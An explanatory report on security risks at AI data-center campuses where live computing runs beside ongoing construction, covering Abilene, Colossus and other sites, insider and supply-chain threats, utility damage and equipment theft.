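# Running AI Data Centers While the Campus Is Still Being Built: Security During Phased Commissioning

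## Why do AI campuses start running models before construction is finished?

An AI campus is a group of very large buildings on one site that house the computers companies use to train AI models and run them for users. Builders finish the campus one building, or sometimes one room, at a time, and the owner starts using each part once it is ready, which is called phased commissioning. A live zone and a construction zone therefore sit side by side, often for a year or more. In the live zone, computers already run real work and the operator's full security should apply. In the construction zone, the builder is still in charge, security is looser and the workforce changes daily. At the campus OpenAI uses in Abilene, Texas, one building was running in September 2025 and seven were still under construction (Oracle, 2025).

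Abilene makes a convenient example throughout, because its builders, its financiers and the state of Texas have all published details of it.

### The parts of a campus

The basic unit is the data hall, a room of racks (tall cabinets of computers) arranged in rows. According to ENR's *Project Team Pushes Limits on Abilene Data Center Job*, each building at Abilene has four data halls of 106,000 square feet around a central utility hall. Each hall supports up to 500 racks and 25 megawatts of computing load, or 100 megawatts per building. Water in a closed loop runs right up to the chips and carries their heat out to chillers.

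Other parts serve the whole campus. Abilene has two substations, which lower the grid's high voltage to a level the buildings can use, and a gas-fired power plant. Crusoe (2025), the company developing the site, also plans to connect hundreds of thousands of chips across all eight buildings on "a single integrated network fabric", meaning the switches and cables that let many chips work on one job. So a building that is still a steel frame today will eventually join the same network as the one that has been running models for a year.

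A second, less visible network controls the building's power, cooling and doors. Its computers and controllers are called operational technology (OT), and the builder's crews have to install and configure them.

### Who is on the site

One company could in principle own the land, the building, the chips and the model. At Abilene these belong to different firms.

Lancium's role is limited to finding the land and providing the power infrastructure (Robb, 2025, *Stargate Attracts More Funding for Texas-Sized AI Factory*). Crusoe is both developer and operator. It announced that it would design, build and run the first two buildings, with funds managed by Blue Owl and Primary Digital Infrastructure as joint sponsors (Crusoe, 2024). Oracle is the tenant. Siegler, quoting a report in The Information, gives the lease as 15 years and adds that Oracle rents the chips to OpenAI. OpenAI owns neither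 the building nor the chips.

DPR Construction is the general contractor, the firm that runs schedule, safety and logistics on the site. The electrical and mechanical firms would normally work under it, but on this project they report directly to the owner, according to Associated Construction Publications. ENR counts about 90 subcontractors below these lead firms.

OpenAI deals with Oracle, Oracle with Crusoe, Crusoe with the contractors, and the contractors with everyone else. The AI company, which perhaps has the most to lose from a stolen model, is therefore several contracts removed from the people who manage the construction gate. It can still have some influence over security. King & Spalding's *Building Data Centers* (2025), a law firm's guide, describes the "build-to-suit lease", in which a landlord builds to the tenant's specifications, and a tenant can include security requirements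 in those. The guide also notes that an experienced technology company building for its own use may want closer involvement in design and construction, partly to protect its information and equipment. Such a company has far fewer intermediaries to manage.

### From shell to first workload

Crews first build a shell, which consists of the foundations, steel frame, roof and outer walls. At Abilene, crews used prefabricated panels to enclose each of the first two shells in less than eight weeks. Fitting out the inside is a separate job, sometimes with a separate permit. The Texas Department of Licensing and Regulation's *Architectural Barriers Project Details Page* (2024) for Building 1 describes an office and data hall going into an existing shell, with work scheduled from December 2024 to September 2025.

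During the fit-out, crews install switchgear, backup power, pumps, pipes and cable, and connect the building to the substation. The power comes on in stages. *Abilene Data Center Development*, an account by Mortenson, which built the substations, mentions several "check-out" energizations as different portions of the data center went through testing while construction continued around them.

The testing is commissioning proper. The industry usually counts five levels, and FMJ's *Beyond Traditional*, by Travis Short, who heads commissioning at Fleet Data Centers, describes them in detail:

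1. Factory testing. Engineers test the generators, switchgear, chillers and backup power units at the manufacturer's plant, before anything ships.
2. Delivery and installation. Inspectors check that each item arrived complete and in good condition, then that crews installed it properly. This includes torque checks on all the connections, pressure tests and a flush of the pipes.
3. Startup. The equipment gets power, and the control systems come online with their alarms, sensors and network addresses.
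4. Functional performance testing. Each system runs under a measured load, and engineers compare the results with the design.
5. Integrated systems test. The whole facility runs together while the testers cut the utility supply or fail a piece of equipment, at several load levels. Nobody may intervene; the building has to recover by itself.

(Short adds a level 0 for design review and a level 6 for turnover. Names vary too: Mission Critical, a trade magazine, has "set in place" for level 2.)

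Data centers are tested so much because they have to keep their computers running through power failures, broken parts and maintenance. Short gives the example of a 12-megawatt center where level 4 tests showed that badly tuned fan controls in the cooling towers were making the cooling unstable. Engineers retuned the controls, and at level 5 the hall stayed within its temperature limits through a simulated cooling-tower failure.

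Two details in this sequence matter for security. First, the OT starts running at level 3, well before the hall does any useful computing, so contractors are setting up the controls of a future live zone while it is still a building site. Second, Short's scheme covers mechanical, electrical, control and life-safety systems but does not mention door locks, cameras or intruder alarms. An owner can add them to the program, but a pass at level 5, as Short describes it, proves that a hall will stay powered and cool, not that it is secure.

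Levels 4 and 5 of commissioning do not strictly need the chips, because engineers can use load banks, machines that draw power and give off heat much as racks would. The cautious order is therefore to finish the integrated test, hand over the hall and only then bring in the racks. Actual schedules seem less orderly. Oracle began delivering racks to Abilene in June 2025, three months before the fit-out of Building 1 was due to end. Some halls may have passed their tests well before others, since crews were working in several at once, or racks may have gone in before the last tests. The published dates are consistent with either explanation.

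Handover, when responsibility passes from builder to operator, also happens in more than one step. After the contractors hand a building to Crusoe, Oracle still has to fill it with racks and deliver the working computers to OpenAI. In September 2026, an Oracle executive told investors that six of the eight buildings had gone to the customer, which Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* took to mean that the chips were installed and ready to use. A claim that a building has been "delivered" is unclear unless it specifies who delivered it and to whom.

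Model weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who copies them can run the model. A new rack holds none, even while technicians power it up, connect it and test it with dummy calculations. Weights can first be present once the machines have power, storage and a network connection and the AI company starts its first real workload. For inference (running a finished model), the weights have to be copied in before the model can produce an answer. During training, they are created on site and become more valuable as the run goes on. Crusoe announced in September 2025 that Abilene was already running early training and inference workloads, so some weights were almost certainly on the campus by then. Crusoe did not name the models, so the value of those weights is unclear.

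### Why owners do not wait

Power is probably the strongest reason, because it arrives in large steps. Abilene's early grid connection, a 200-megawatt substation, could supply only two of the eight buildings, and those two ran in 2025. Mortenson didn't energize the first transformer of the second substation, which has a capacity of one gigawatt, until December 2025. It used three temporary transformers to get the whole substation running by March 2026. The problem is general. In ENR's *AI Data Centers Become City-Scale Infrastructure, Prompting New Industry Playbook*, Patrick Hughes of the National Electrical Manufacturers Association ranks "speed to power" as the industry's first concern, and Allison Weus of the consultancy Wood Mackenzie says developers add their own generators and batteries because "they are desperate to get online".

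Leaving a finished building idle is also expensive. Epoch AI estimates the capital cost of one Abilene building at about $3.9 billion. On the very rough assumption that this investment loses its value evenly over five years (the structure will last longer, but the chips may not), an idle building loses around $65 million a month. By Epoch AI's dates, the first building opened about 13 months before the last two, so waiting for the whole campus would have meant more than a year of these losses on the first building.

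Customers also want their capacity early. A data center contract typically sets a ready-for-service date, by which the customer must be able to use the capacity. The first two Abilene buildings had a tenant for all their space by October 2024, with occupancy expected in the first half of 2025. Demand can also add buildings after construction has begun. Six months into the job, Crusoe asked the builders to go from two buildings to eight. Crusoe (2025) dates the start of the other six to March 2025, when the first two were still unfinished, so some of the overlap at Abilene came from an expansion the builders had not originally planned for.

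Phased construction also suits the builders because it keeps trained crews together. DPR's preconstruction lead describes the crews as playing "hopscotch", with the team that finishes hall A moving on to hall C. This is efficient, and it also means that the people who know exactly how the live hall was wired are still working nearby on the campus.

### What there is to protect

Three things are at stake on such a site, and they call for different defenses.

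The first is model weights, which the research organization RAND (2024) singles out because a thief who copies them gets the result of all the data, computing power and know-how that went into the model. The thief then needs little more than the hardware to run them. Copying leaves the original in place, so the owner may not notice the theft.

The second thing to protect is the equipment. Chips and power gear are worth stealing and easy to damage, and someone who tampers with a machine may also gain access to the model weights.

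The third concern is uninterrupted operation. A severed cable or a tripped breaker can stop a training run without exposing any of the model's weights. Commissioning deals mostly with this concern, but RAND's study deliberately leaves it out and covers only theft of the weights. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) aims to protect confidentiality, integrity and availability together. These aims can conflict. For example, RAND's strictest level would forbid plugging an outside device into the isolated network even to fix a critical fault, which protects the weights but prolongs the outage.

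Research know-how is arguably a fourth asset. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) gives it a separate five-level scale because a short conversation or a glimpse of a screen can leak it.

For weights, the usual yardstick is RAND's scale of security levels, SL1 to SL5, each defined by the attackers it should stop:

- SL1 can probably stop amateurs, including experienced hackers who attack at random.
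- SL2 can probably stop most professional attackers who act opportunistically and put only moderate effort into any one target.
- SL3 can probably stop criminal syndicates and insiders, such as disgruntled employees.
- SL4 can probably stop most standard operations by the leading state hacking groups and intelligence agencies.
- SL5 could plausibly stop most of the top-priority operations of the most capable states, of which there are only a handful.

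RAND's threat model for SL2 does not include insiders. RAND's examples of insiders are employees, but an electrician with a valid badge and a reason to be near the live hall poses much the same problem. A campus that wants to protect against threats from its construction workforce therefore needs to aim for SL3 or above.

No one had achieved SL5 when RAND wrote its report, and RAND judged it impossible at the time. Thiergart and colleagues want AI companies to be able to reach it by 2028 or 2029, against an opponent they compare to 1,000 experts with years to work and up to $1 billion. Their first draft starts with facility construction and other slow work because a company cannot retrofit it on short notice.

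## How much do live computing and construction overlap at real campuses?

At five large AI campuses, live computing and construction overlap, or will overlap, for 13 to 33 months. Most of the dates behind that range are estimates. Companies publicize the first opening at a campus but seldom announce later ones, so the best public timelines come from Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute that works them out from satellite images, permits and company statements.

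### Stargate Abilene, building by building

Crews began clearing land for the first two Abilene buildings around the end of May 2024, and the first racks arrived in June 2025. These are Epoch AI's dates from then on:

| Date | Buildings live | State of the rest |
|---|---|---|
| September 26, 2025 | 1 | Fit-out under way in Building 2; some chillers in place at Building 3; roof on Building 4; large substation unfinished |
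| December 24, 2025 | 2 | Three weeks later, signs of work at Building 3 and few or no chillers at Buildings 5 to 8 |
| May 23, 2026 (estimate) | 4 | Buildings 5 to 8 unfinished; all four have roofs by late July |
| September 10, 2026 | 6 | Buildings 7 and 8 unfinished |
| November 1, 2026 (estimate) | 8 | Microsoft's expansion still to come next door |

Epoch AI counts only Building 1 as live in September 2025, because a satellite image from September 26 shows cars parked neatly there but trucks and construction equipment still around Building 2. Crusoe announced on September 30 that the "first phase" was live, which would make the count two, since that phase consists of Buildings 1 and 2.

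It is less certain how many buildings were operating at Abilene in the spring of 2026. On April 17, Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026) listed four buildings as operating. Five days later, Oracle wrote that 200 megawatts were running there, about two buildings' worth. Epoch AI now dates the start of operations in Buildings 3 and 4 to late May, although both had looked complete from above since March.

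Epoch AI's entry for July 28 lists four buildings as live, while Oracle's statement of September 10 lists six. These figures are compatible because the remaining buildings already had roofs in July, and satellite images can't show the fit-out underneath. Epoch AI also takes time to update its figures. Its changelog, *AI data centers updates*, shows that it added the fifth and sixth buildings only on October 28, so its data still showed four live buildings for about seven weeks after Oracle's statement.

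Oracle gave no date for Buildings 7 and 8. Epoch AI estimates early November for Building 8, assuming it needed the same seven months as Building 3 from a similar stage. But Epoch AI now dates Building 3 to late May, which makes the interval eight months, so late November would be more consistent.

In the same September call, Oracle told investors that OpenAI's flagship model GPT-6 Astra "was trained at our site in Abilene", according to Constellation Research's *Oracle Q1 strong and so is capital expenditures*. Oracle did not say when the training took place or in which buildings. But up to that point, construction had been under way whenever the campus had working computers, so OpenAI must have trained at least one clearly valuable model there while crews were building nearby.

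The exposure also grew over the 13 months from the first opening to the last. Measured as the total time each building ran while others were unfinished, it came to about 38 building-months on Epoch AI's dates, two thirds of them after late May 2026. So the exposure was greatest near the end, when the campus must have looked almost finished.

Construction may continue for some time. OpenAI had planned to expand the site from 1.2 to 2.1 gigawatts but changed its mind, and Epoch AI reports that Microsoft then partnered with Crusoe for the adjacent 900 megawatts. Microsoft has reportedly leased two buildings there. Building them would keep crews working beside OpenAI's eight buildings, under contracts OpenAI does not control. How much this matters for security depends on whether the two sites share gates, roads, workers or power.

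### Builders and permanent staff

More than 6,000 people a day reportedly worked on construction at Abilene. Hunt and McAfee (2026) report in *Officials say data centers can boost local economies* that data centers have spurred a housing crisis in the city, presumably in part because so many workers came from elsewhere.

A finished data center needs far fewer people. Suppose the completed campus employs 2,000. At the peak, 6,000 builders would outnumber permanent staff three to one. The ratio is probably higher during the overlap, because an operator has little reason to hire for buildings that aren't open. With two of the eight buildings live, a proportionate staff would be 500, and 6,000 builders would outnumber them twelve to one. These numbers are rough, but under any plausible assumption, most badge holders at Abilene in early 2026 were builders.

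### Overlap inside one building

Counting whole buildings makes live computing and construction look more separate than they are. Crews finish the halls of an Abilene building one at a time, so one hall can be ready for racks while electricians are still working in the next. This may have happened in Building 1.

Building 2 may be an even better example. SynMax, which sells monitoring of energy projects, flew a drone with a thermal camera over the campus late in 2025. SynMax's *Vulcan Weekly Research* describes every heat exchanger at Buildings 1 and 2 as warm, and calls this "definitive evidence" of live AI workloads. The flight seems to have been some weeks before December 24, when crews were due to finish the four halls of Building 2, according to a state filing. If SynMax is right, computers were running in Building 2 while part of the building was still a work site.

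"Definitive" is too strong, though, because the load banks that engineers use in commissioning also give off heat. SynMax expects the first heat from Buildings 3 and 4 to come from tests. It thinks test heat will be patchy or intermittent, whereas the heat at Building 2 was even, but a full-load test of the whole building could look the same on a single flight.

### Colossus and Colossus 2

Elon Musk's AI company xAI, now SpaceXAI, is a clearer case of construction around a running system. It built its first data center in a closed Electrolux factory in Memphis, Tennessee. CRE Daily's *Colossus 2 Becomes Fastest Growing AI Data Center In The World* puts the building time at 122 days. According to Epoch AI's *Colossus 1*, work began in late April 2024 and the first computers were running by mid-August.

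The expansion began immediately. By February 2025 the building held 200,000 chips, and xAI reported running jobs on more than 150,000 of them. It added another 30,000 by July. All of these chips went into one building, so crews were almost certainly installing racks there during a training run.

The cooling and power equipment also changed while the computers were running. In September 2025 the site had fewer air-cooled chillers, new large cooling towers, and a third substation that was not yet connected. Epoch AI lowered its estimate of the site's computing power from 340 to 268 megawatts during the changeover and raised it again in November. It estimates power partly by counting cooling equipment, so the dip may not mean that xAI switched off any computers. Still, replacing the cooling of a running data center is riskier than putting up a new building beside it, because the live hall depends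 on the equipment that the crews are working on.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* describes what were probably storage containers on an unpaved lot beside Colossus 1 in October 2025, more than a year after it opened. The report concludes that a site's official operational date does not mark the end of its development. By February 2026, the last of the old chillers had been disconnected or removed, and the third substation appeared to be connected. Anthropic, which makes Claude, agreed in May 2026 to rent all of Colossus 1, so it probably moved into a building with little construction left.

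xAI bought a million-square-foot warehouse for Colossus 2, also in Memphis, in March 2025. Bisnow's *Musk's xAI Building Massive Memphis Data Center Hub At Record Speed*, citing the research firm SemiAnalysis, reported 200 megawatts "up and running" six months later. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* dates the first cluster of about 110,000 chips to October. According to Epoch AI, the site had enough chillers for 200 megawatts in early September, but its gas turbines were not yet fully connected, so Bisnow's figure may refer to installed equipment rather than running computers.

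The gap was larger in January 2026, when Musk posted that Colossus 2 was operational as the "First Gigawatt training cluster in the world". According to 3DTested's *Elon Musk's xAI Colossus 2 is nowhere near 1 gigawatt capacity*, the site had only 350 megawatts of cooling. Epoch AI estimates 239 megawatts of computing for that month, 490 for April and 946 for June. By November, its overview of the largest sites listed 1,246 megawatts. By these figures, the campus grew about fivefold in ten months while it was running.

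In mid-June 2026, the roof of Building 3 was half complete, and Epoch AI expected the building to be finished in February 2027. The main power supply was also changing. The Nashville Focal's *Musk's Colossus 2 AI Data Center Now Drawing Power From TVA Grid* (2026) reported the connection to the regional grid on December 1, more than a year after the first cluster started on gas turbines. ServerNews's *Spam и Gun Range* (2026) reports that Musk has also announced two further sites across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi. Because those sites are separate, they enlarge the project without putting more crews next to the Memphis halls.

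Other companies now have something to lose at Colossus 2. Epoch AI lists Anthropic and Cursor, which makes a coding tool, as users alongside SpaceXAI, the owner. Anthropic's use dates from June 2026, when the roof was half-built. measuredai reports in *xAI's Colossus Cluster* that Google has signed for about 110,000 chips from October 2026. Anthropic and Google both compete with SpaceXAI, so as customers they depend on a rival to manage the construction site next to their models.

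### Longer and later overlaps

Amazon's campus near New Carlisle, Indiana, which Anthropic uses, has the longest overlap of the five. Its many smaller buildings open in batches. Epoch AI's *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle* dates the first seven to June 2025, followed by four in December, five in March 2026 and two in October, for a total of 18. It projects that the last 14 will open in March 2028.

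That last date is poorly supported. It is estimated from building foundations that Epoch AI says were visible in May 2026, but Epoch AI's June 3 entry describes the same land as bare. If the June entry is correct, the opening will probably be later and the overlap longer.

New Carlisle also shows that a campus can be called "fully operational" when only some of its buildings are live. DataCenterNews' *AWS's $11bn Indiana data centre powers Anthropic's AI growth* (2025) described the campus that way as of October 2025, when seven buildings were live by Epoch AI's count.

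Stargate Shackelford, a ten-building campus 20 kilometers from the Abilene site, had no live computing as of July 2026. Vantage is developing the campus, Oracle will own the chips, and OpenAI will use them. In *OpenAI Stargate Shackelford*, Epoch AI expects the first building to be operating in August 2027 and the tenth in November 2028. It adds six months for commissioning and installation to each building's completion date in a Texas state filing. Vantage has promised the first building for late 2026, which Epoch AI explains is the handover to the tenant. The tenant's people may therefore spend half a year or more installing racks in a finished shell while Vantage's crews put up the next ones.

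No building at Shackelford is live yet, so its owners can still plan the boundary between live and unfinished buildings before computing and construction overlap. Abilene's owners had less chance to do this because their campus grew from two buildings to eight partway through construction.

| Campus | Chip owner and users | First live | Last expected opening | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stargate Abilene | Oracle; OpenAI | September 2025 | November 2026 (estimate) | 13 months, longer with Microsoft's buildings |
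| Colossus 1 | SpaceXAI; now Anthropic | August 2024 | Upgrades done by February 2026 | Up to 18 months, in one building |
| Colossus 2 | SpaceXAI; Anthropic, Cursor, SpaceXAI | October 2025 | February 2027 (estimate) | 16 months |
| New Carlisle | Amazon; Anthropic | June 2025 | March 2028 (estimate) | 33 months |
| Shackelford | Oracle; OpenAI | August 2027 (estimate) | November 2028 (estimate) | 15 months |

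Meta's Prometheus in Ohio doesn't fit easily into such a table because it is spread over more than one site. According to Epoch AI's figures, its computing capacity rose by about 55% between late February and late May 2026, so Meta was installing equipment on a large scale while earlier halls were running. The figures don't show whether any of that work was next to a live hall, because Epoch AI counts buildings up to roughly 10 kilometers apart as one data center. At that distance, a fence between construction and live halls matters much less.

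### What images and permits can establish

Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains how the institute arrives at its figures. Analysts find the cooling equipment in a satellite image, count the units and their fans, and estimate how much heat each unit can remove. Nearly all the electricity that a computer uses turns into heat, so the cooling indicates the power:

IT power = cooling capacity per unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

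IT power is what the computers and their network can draw, and the overhead allows for heat from lighting and power equipment. Epoch AI multiplies the result by 1.2 for the big cloud companies, and usually by 1.4 for others, to get the power of the whole facility. When it knows the number and type of chips, it calculates the power from those instead, which it considers more reliable.

The method estimates size reasonably well. Actual cooling capacity could in theory be half or twice the estimate, but where Epoch AI had another figure for comparison, its estimates were between 77% and 118% of that figure. At Abilene, six sources for one building's total facility power ranged from 139 to 190 megawatts, and Epoch AI settled on 147.

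It is harder to tell when a building starts work, because cooling equipment outside does not prove that there are computers inside. Without better evidence, Epoch AI assumes that a building starts work 150 days after its roof is complete, and later if the cooling or power is still missing. It also notes that some companies call a site "operational" when it is drawing power, and others when the first cluster of computers is online.

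Parked cars are a weaker clue. In March 2026, Epoch AI judged that Buildings 3 and 4 at Abilene were not fully in use, partly because fewer cars were parked beside them than beside Buildings 1 and 2. Oracle's statement in April confirmed what the cars had suggested. But according to the Federation of American Scientists report, vehicles are weak evidence because they show only that staff are probably present, and satellite images are much better for tracking construction than operations.

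Images are most useful for checking announcements about the building itself. The same report covers a data center in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, whose developer announced in April 2025 that the steel structures were complete. An image from earlier that month shows that crews had not finished the foundations, and the steel was only nearing completion around August.

Permits describe the inside of a building, down to the number of halls, but they record only what was planned. One filing listed Building 4 at Abilene as due by late March 2026, roughly two months before Epoch AI thinks it opened. Commercial databases can also be wrong. Industrial Information Resources lists July 31, 2025 as the start date for both of the first Abilene buildings, two months before Crusoe's announcement. That date deserves little weight, because the same database gave a start date of November 28, 2025 for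 two Microsoft units in Virginia. SynMax's *Vulcan Holiday Update* reports that drone observations showed those units still under active construction on December 16.

Heat is the most direct outside evidence of use, and it may become easier to collect. HotSat-2, a satellite launched in March 2026, can take thermal images with a resolution of up to 3.5 meters, according to the Federation of American Scientists report. That should be fine enough to tell a warm building from a cold one. The images would not show whether the heat comes from a load test or a training run, or which of four halls under one roof holds model weights and which still has electricians working in it. Outsiders depend on the operator or its customer to disclose that.

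## What can go wrong in a live hall because of the building work next door?

Construction next door can shut down a live hall or damage its equipment in several ways, many of which can happen by accident. Stealing a model's weights through the construction site is much harder, but would probably do far more harm. No publicly known case links building work at a data center to stolen weights.

| Path from the construction zone | Model weights | Equipment | Continuous operation |
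|---|---|---|---|
| Entry with a valid construction badge | Only with further steps | Yes | Yes |
| Tampering before a hall opens | Yes, for a skilled attacker | Yes | Yes |
| Damage to shared utilities | No | Sometimes | Yes |
| Theft from storage yards | No, if the chips are new | Yes | Sometimes |
| Observation of layouts and routines | Indirectly | Indirectly | Indirectly |

### Entry with a valid badge

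Someone who climbs the fence has to avoid the guards, but someone with a construction badge has every reason to be on the site. Chow (2026), in *Broken Bones, Lawsuits, and NDAs*, a TIME investigation of worker safety at Abilene, cites an Oracle figure of some 8,000 people who have worked on the first campus there. Suppose that one construction worker in 10,000 would help a thief or a saboteur. The chance of at least one such person among 8,000 is then

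1 − (1 − 1/10,000)^8,000 ≈ 55%

For a permanent staff of 500, the chance would be about 5%. The rate of one in 10,000 is made up, but with any small rate the risk grows roughly in proportion to the number of people. Vetting helps a lot but doesn't remove the risk. If background checks kept out nine in ten of the people who pose a threat, the chance for the 8,000 would fall to about 8%, still higher than the 5% for 500 unvetted staff.

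A malicious worker could seriously damage a live hall without knowing anything about AI, because power and cooling equipment is easy to break. An honest worker could do the same damage by mistaking a live electrical panel for a dead one, and such mistakes are probably the more common danger.

*AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda for the field, ranks insiders among the most significant risks for weight theft and describes a single compromised insider taking years of research within minutes. But such an insider already has a login to the systems that hold the research, which a pipefitter doesn't. A builder might still help a thief by working with someone who has a login.

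The industry has become more worried about human threats in general. *The New Front Line* (Kleyman, 2026) reports a survey by AFCOM, an association of data center professionals, in which 61% of respondents ranked human threats among their top concerns, compared with 58% for ransomware. Human threats came top for the first time in ten years. About 84% of respondents had changed their physical security requirements in the past one to two years, and stronger vetting of vendors and contractors was among the most common changes.

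The ranking deserves less weight than the 84%. The three-point lead could be chance, since Kleyman gives no sample size and even with 400 respondents each percentage would have a margin of error of about five points. "Human threats" also includes everyone from employees to outside attackers, with no separate figure for construction workers. Above all, the survey measures what professionals worry about rather than how often incidents happened.

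### Tampering before a hall opens

A hall under construction has no weights to steal, but someone could prepare a later theft or failure while the equipment is still easy to reach. *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, a report from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), treats this as one of three neglected kinds of attack. It describes attackers who leave a hidden way in by altering hardware or infrastructure, such as cables, cooling or power systems, before it is installed. The other two kinds are measuring the emissions of running machines and moving stolen weights out of the building.

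Erich Grunewald and Asher Brass Gershovich wrote the report using interviews with and input from 21 experts in cyber and hardware security. They prioritized weaknesses that are specific to AI hardware, that require a state's skills to exploit, and that several vendors share responsibility for defending against. "Neglected" is therefore an expert judgment about where defenses are thin. It is little evidence of how often such attacks occur, and IAPS gives no count of them.

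Responsibility on large campuses is divided among many firms. With about 90 subcontractors at Abilene, a component may pass through several of them between the factory and the rack. IAPS considers parts made in China especially risky, but adds that products from elsewhere may be vulnerable too. Installation is another opportunity for tampering, since the crew has to open and connect the equipment. Commissioning would probably catch a part that performs badly, but it could easily miss a hidden function in one that works perfectly.

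The best-known case of compromise during construction is the US embassy in Moscow. Soviet workers began building a new embassy in 1979, using concrete sections that Soviet plants had cast without American supervision. By 1985, American inspectors had found listening devices in the structure, and the US sent the Soviet workers away. The building then stood unfinished for years. In 1991 the head of the KGB handed over drawings of the devices, but the US did not rely on them. American crews later replaced the top floors, using American materials, and staff moved into the building in 2000.

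The main lesson for data centers is that once a building is suspect, it is very hard to prove that it is clean, and rebuilding costs far more than careful construction would have. In TIME's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says*, Edouard Harris, co-author of a 2025 study of AI data centers, raises a similar concern that dozens of sites could become "stranded assets" because nobody can retrofit them to the required level of security. This is a forecast about sites with weak designs, not a finding that anyone has tampered with them.

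In other respects the comparison is poor. The Soviet state supplied the workers and the concrete on its own territory, so the attacker was in effect the builder. At a campus in Texas, a foreign state would have to recruit someone at a contractor or interfere with a supplier. The embassy's secrets were also largely conversations, which a microphone in a wall can pick up, whereas model weights are stored data. The US discovered the devices before moving in, but a campus that finds a problem in its fifth building already has models running in the first four.

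The typewriters in the old embassy may be a closer parallel. In 1984, American technicians found that the Soviets had hidden devices in some of them that transmitted what the staff typed. The tampered machines handled the secrets directly, which is much nearer to what IAPS describes. The comparison with the building itself is also stronger for campuses abroad, where a host government may have influence over the builders. IAPS expects many AI data centers to be built outside the West because of limits on energy and permits.

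### Damage to utilities that several halls share

Halls on one campus often share substations, water supply and network cables, so an excavator that hits a buried cable on the construction site can affect a live hall. Crews also have to connect each new building to systems that already serve the finished ones, and a mistake during that work can cut power to both.

The building's control systems are a related weakness. In Bloomberg Government's *Data Centers Confront Rising Cyber and Physical Security Threats* (2026), Anthony Ferrante of the consultancy FTI says that people overlook the technology behind cooling, fire suppression and access control, and that someone who compromised it could essentially shut down all the computers. If live and unfinished halls share a control network, a contractor's laptop may be enough to spread malware between them.

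These problems mainly threaten continuous operation, although a long loss of cooling could also damage chips. None of them exposes weights. Developers regularly save copies of a model during training and can restart from the latest one, so a short outage usually means some lost work and a lot of idle equipment. Bloomberg Government reports that even the slightest disruption can have long-term consequences for training, which seems too strong for most short outages.

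Epoch AI's cost estimate suggests that an idle Abilene building loses around $65 million a month. At that rate, an outage costs about $90,000 an hour in idle capital for each building it affects. Backup power and duplicate cables should prevent many such outages, but they help less if the main supply and the spare share a trench.

Deliberate sabotage would follow the same routes. According to TIME, Harris and a co-author warn in the 2025 study that relatively cheap attacks could disable today's top AI data centers for months. A long outage is plausible if an attack destroys equipment that takes months to replace, such as a large transformer. Their warning covers attackers in general, so it doesn't show that the construction zone is the most likely way in.

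Ordinary work by a crew in a live data center can cause a national outage, with no attacker involved. In September 2025, a fire broke out while workers were moving backup batteries at a government data center in Daejeon, South Korea. The fire took more than 600 government systems offline and destroyed a store of civil servants' files that had no outside backup. The site was not an AI campus, and the crew was working inside the facility rather than next door.

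### Theft of copper and chips

Theft is the best-documented risk at data center construction sites, and most of it seems to involve copper. Blair (2026), in *Masked thieves hit Culpeper data center site 3 times in a month*, reports that two masked suspects took more than $200,000 worth of copper and tools from a site in Culpeper County, Virginia. They were still at large in late October, when Potomac Local News published an appeal to the public, *Culpeper sheriff seeks help identifying two suspects* (2026). In Loudoun County, also in Virginia, police arrested three men after stopping a U-Haul carrying about $100,000 of stolen copper wire, allegedly from a data center construction site that the authorities did not name (Oladimeji, 2026).

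Neither theft is known to have affected a live hall. On a campus with one, an outage might cost more than the stolen copper. By the estimate above, one idle building loses $200,000 in a little over two hours, and thieves who cut a cable in use could easily cause a longer outage. The three break-ins at Culpeper in a month are also worrying because someone with a motive other than stealing copper could get in too.

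Chips are far more valuable. Kleyman puts the price of a single Nvidia DGX B200, a computer with eight AI chips, at roughly half a million dollars. Yet the large recorded thefts happened mostly on the road:

- Tom's Hardware's *Data center gear is being hijacked in transit*, relaying an NBC investigation from October 2026, puts the losses at over $100 million since June. A single theft in Reno, Nevada, accounted for $38 million this year. (The headline says "hundreds of millions", which the figures in the article don't clearly support.)
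- Rogelberg (2026), in *Thieves stole an Nvidia-branded truck filled with just 20,000 pounds of sand*, puts the hardware theft problem at $150 million. The sand was a test load for self-driving trucks.
- Bild (2026), in *Thieves Make Off With $11.4 Million in NVIDIA Hardware*, describes six pallets that left Oakland in a truck with the expected company logo and never reached Texas. Bild also mentions burglaries in two California cities in 2025 that involved more than $7.5 million of Nvidia hardware.
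- Morales (2026), in *Cargo thieves target AI data center supplies in $1.3 million heists*, reports that police recovered $300,000 of copper wire and $1 million of equipment at a truck stop near Chicago.

These cases suggest that thieves steal chips before the chips reach a campus, perhaps because racks go into a guarded building soon after delivery. A yard where racks wait for an unfinished hall would be a more tempting target, and construction delays lengthen the wait. In either case, the thief gets hardware but no model weights, and the owner loses money and time while the live halls keep running.

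### What workers can see and measure

Builders inevitably learn where the cables run, which doors people use and when the guards change shifts. This knowledge does no harm by itself, but it makes every other kind of attack easier to plan, and it stays useful after the builders leave. Outsiders can find some of it in permits and satellite images, but those don't show the inside of a finished hall, which the crew that wired it knows well.

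Companies try to protect this knowledge with non-disclosure agreements, but people who sign them can still talk. Two electricians who had signed them at Abilene spoke anonymously to Chow about working conditions. They had good reasons to, and nothing they are quoted as saying would help an attacker, but someone with worse motives could also talk anonymously.

The side-channel attack, another of the three on the IAPS list, is a more technical form of observation. Computers give off small electromagnetic signals and draw slightly different amounts of power depending on what they are calculating. An attacker who measures these closely enough may be able to infer secrets, such as the keys that unlock encrypted files. IAPS thinks today's AI hardware is probably poorly defended against this, and notes that independent researchers can hardly check because the designs are secret.

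Construction next door could make such measurements easier, since unfamiliar equipment and long stays near the wall of a live hall attract little attention on a building site. How much an attacker could learn from that distance is not publicly known. Thiergart and colleagues draw on US government rules for rooms that hold intelligence secrets in their security standard, including the rules on containing such signals, so they evidently take the risk seriously for the most valuable models.

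### Why access to the building is not access to the weights

The company that guards a data center usually has no access to the data in it. Erich Sanchack, head of the data center services firm Salute, told Bloomberg Government that the firm's work is like building a road without controlling the traffic. The owners of the data protect it themselves, largely with encryption.

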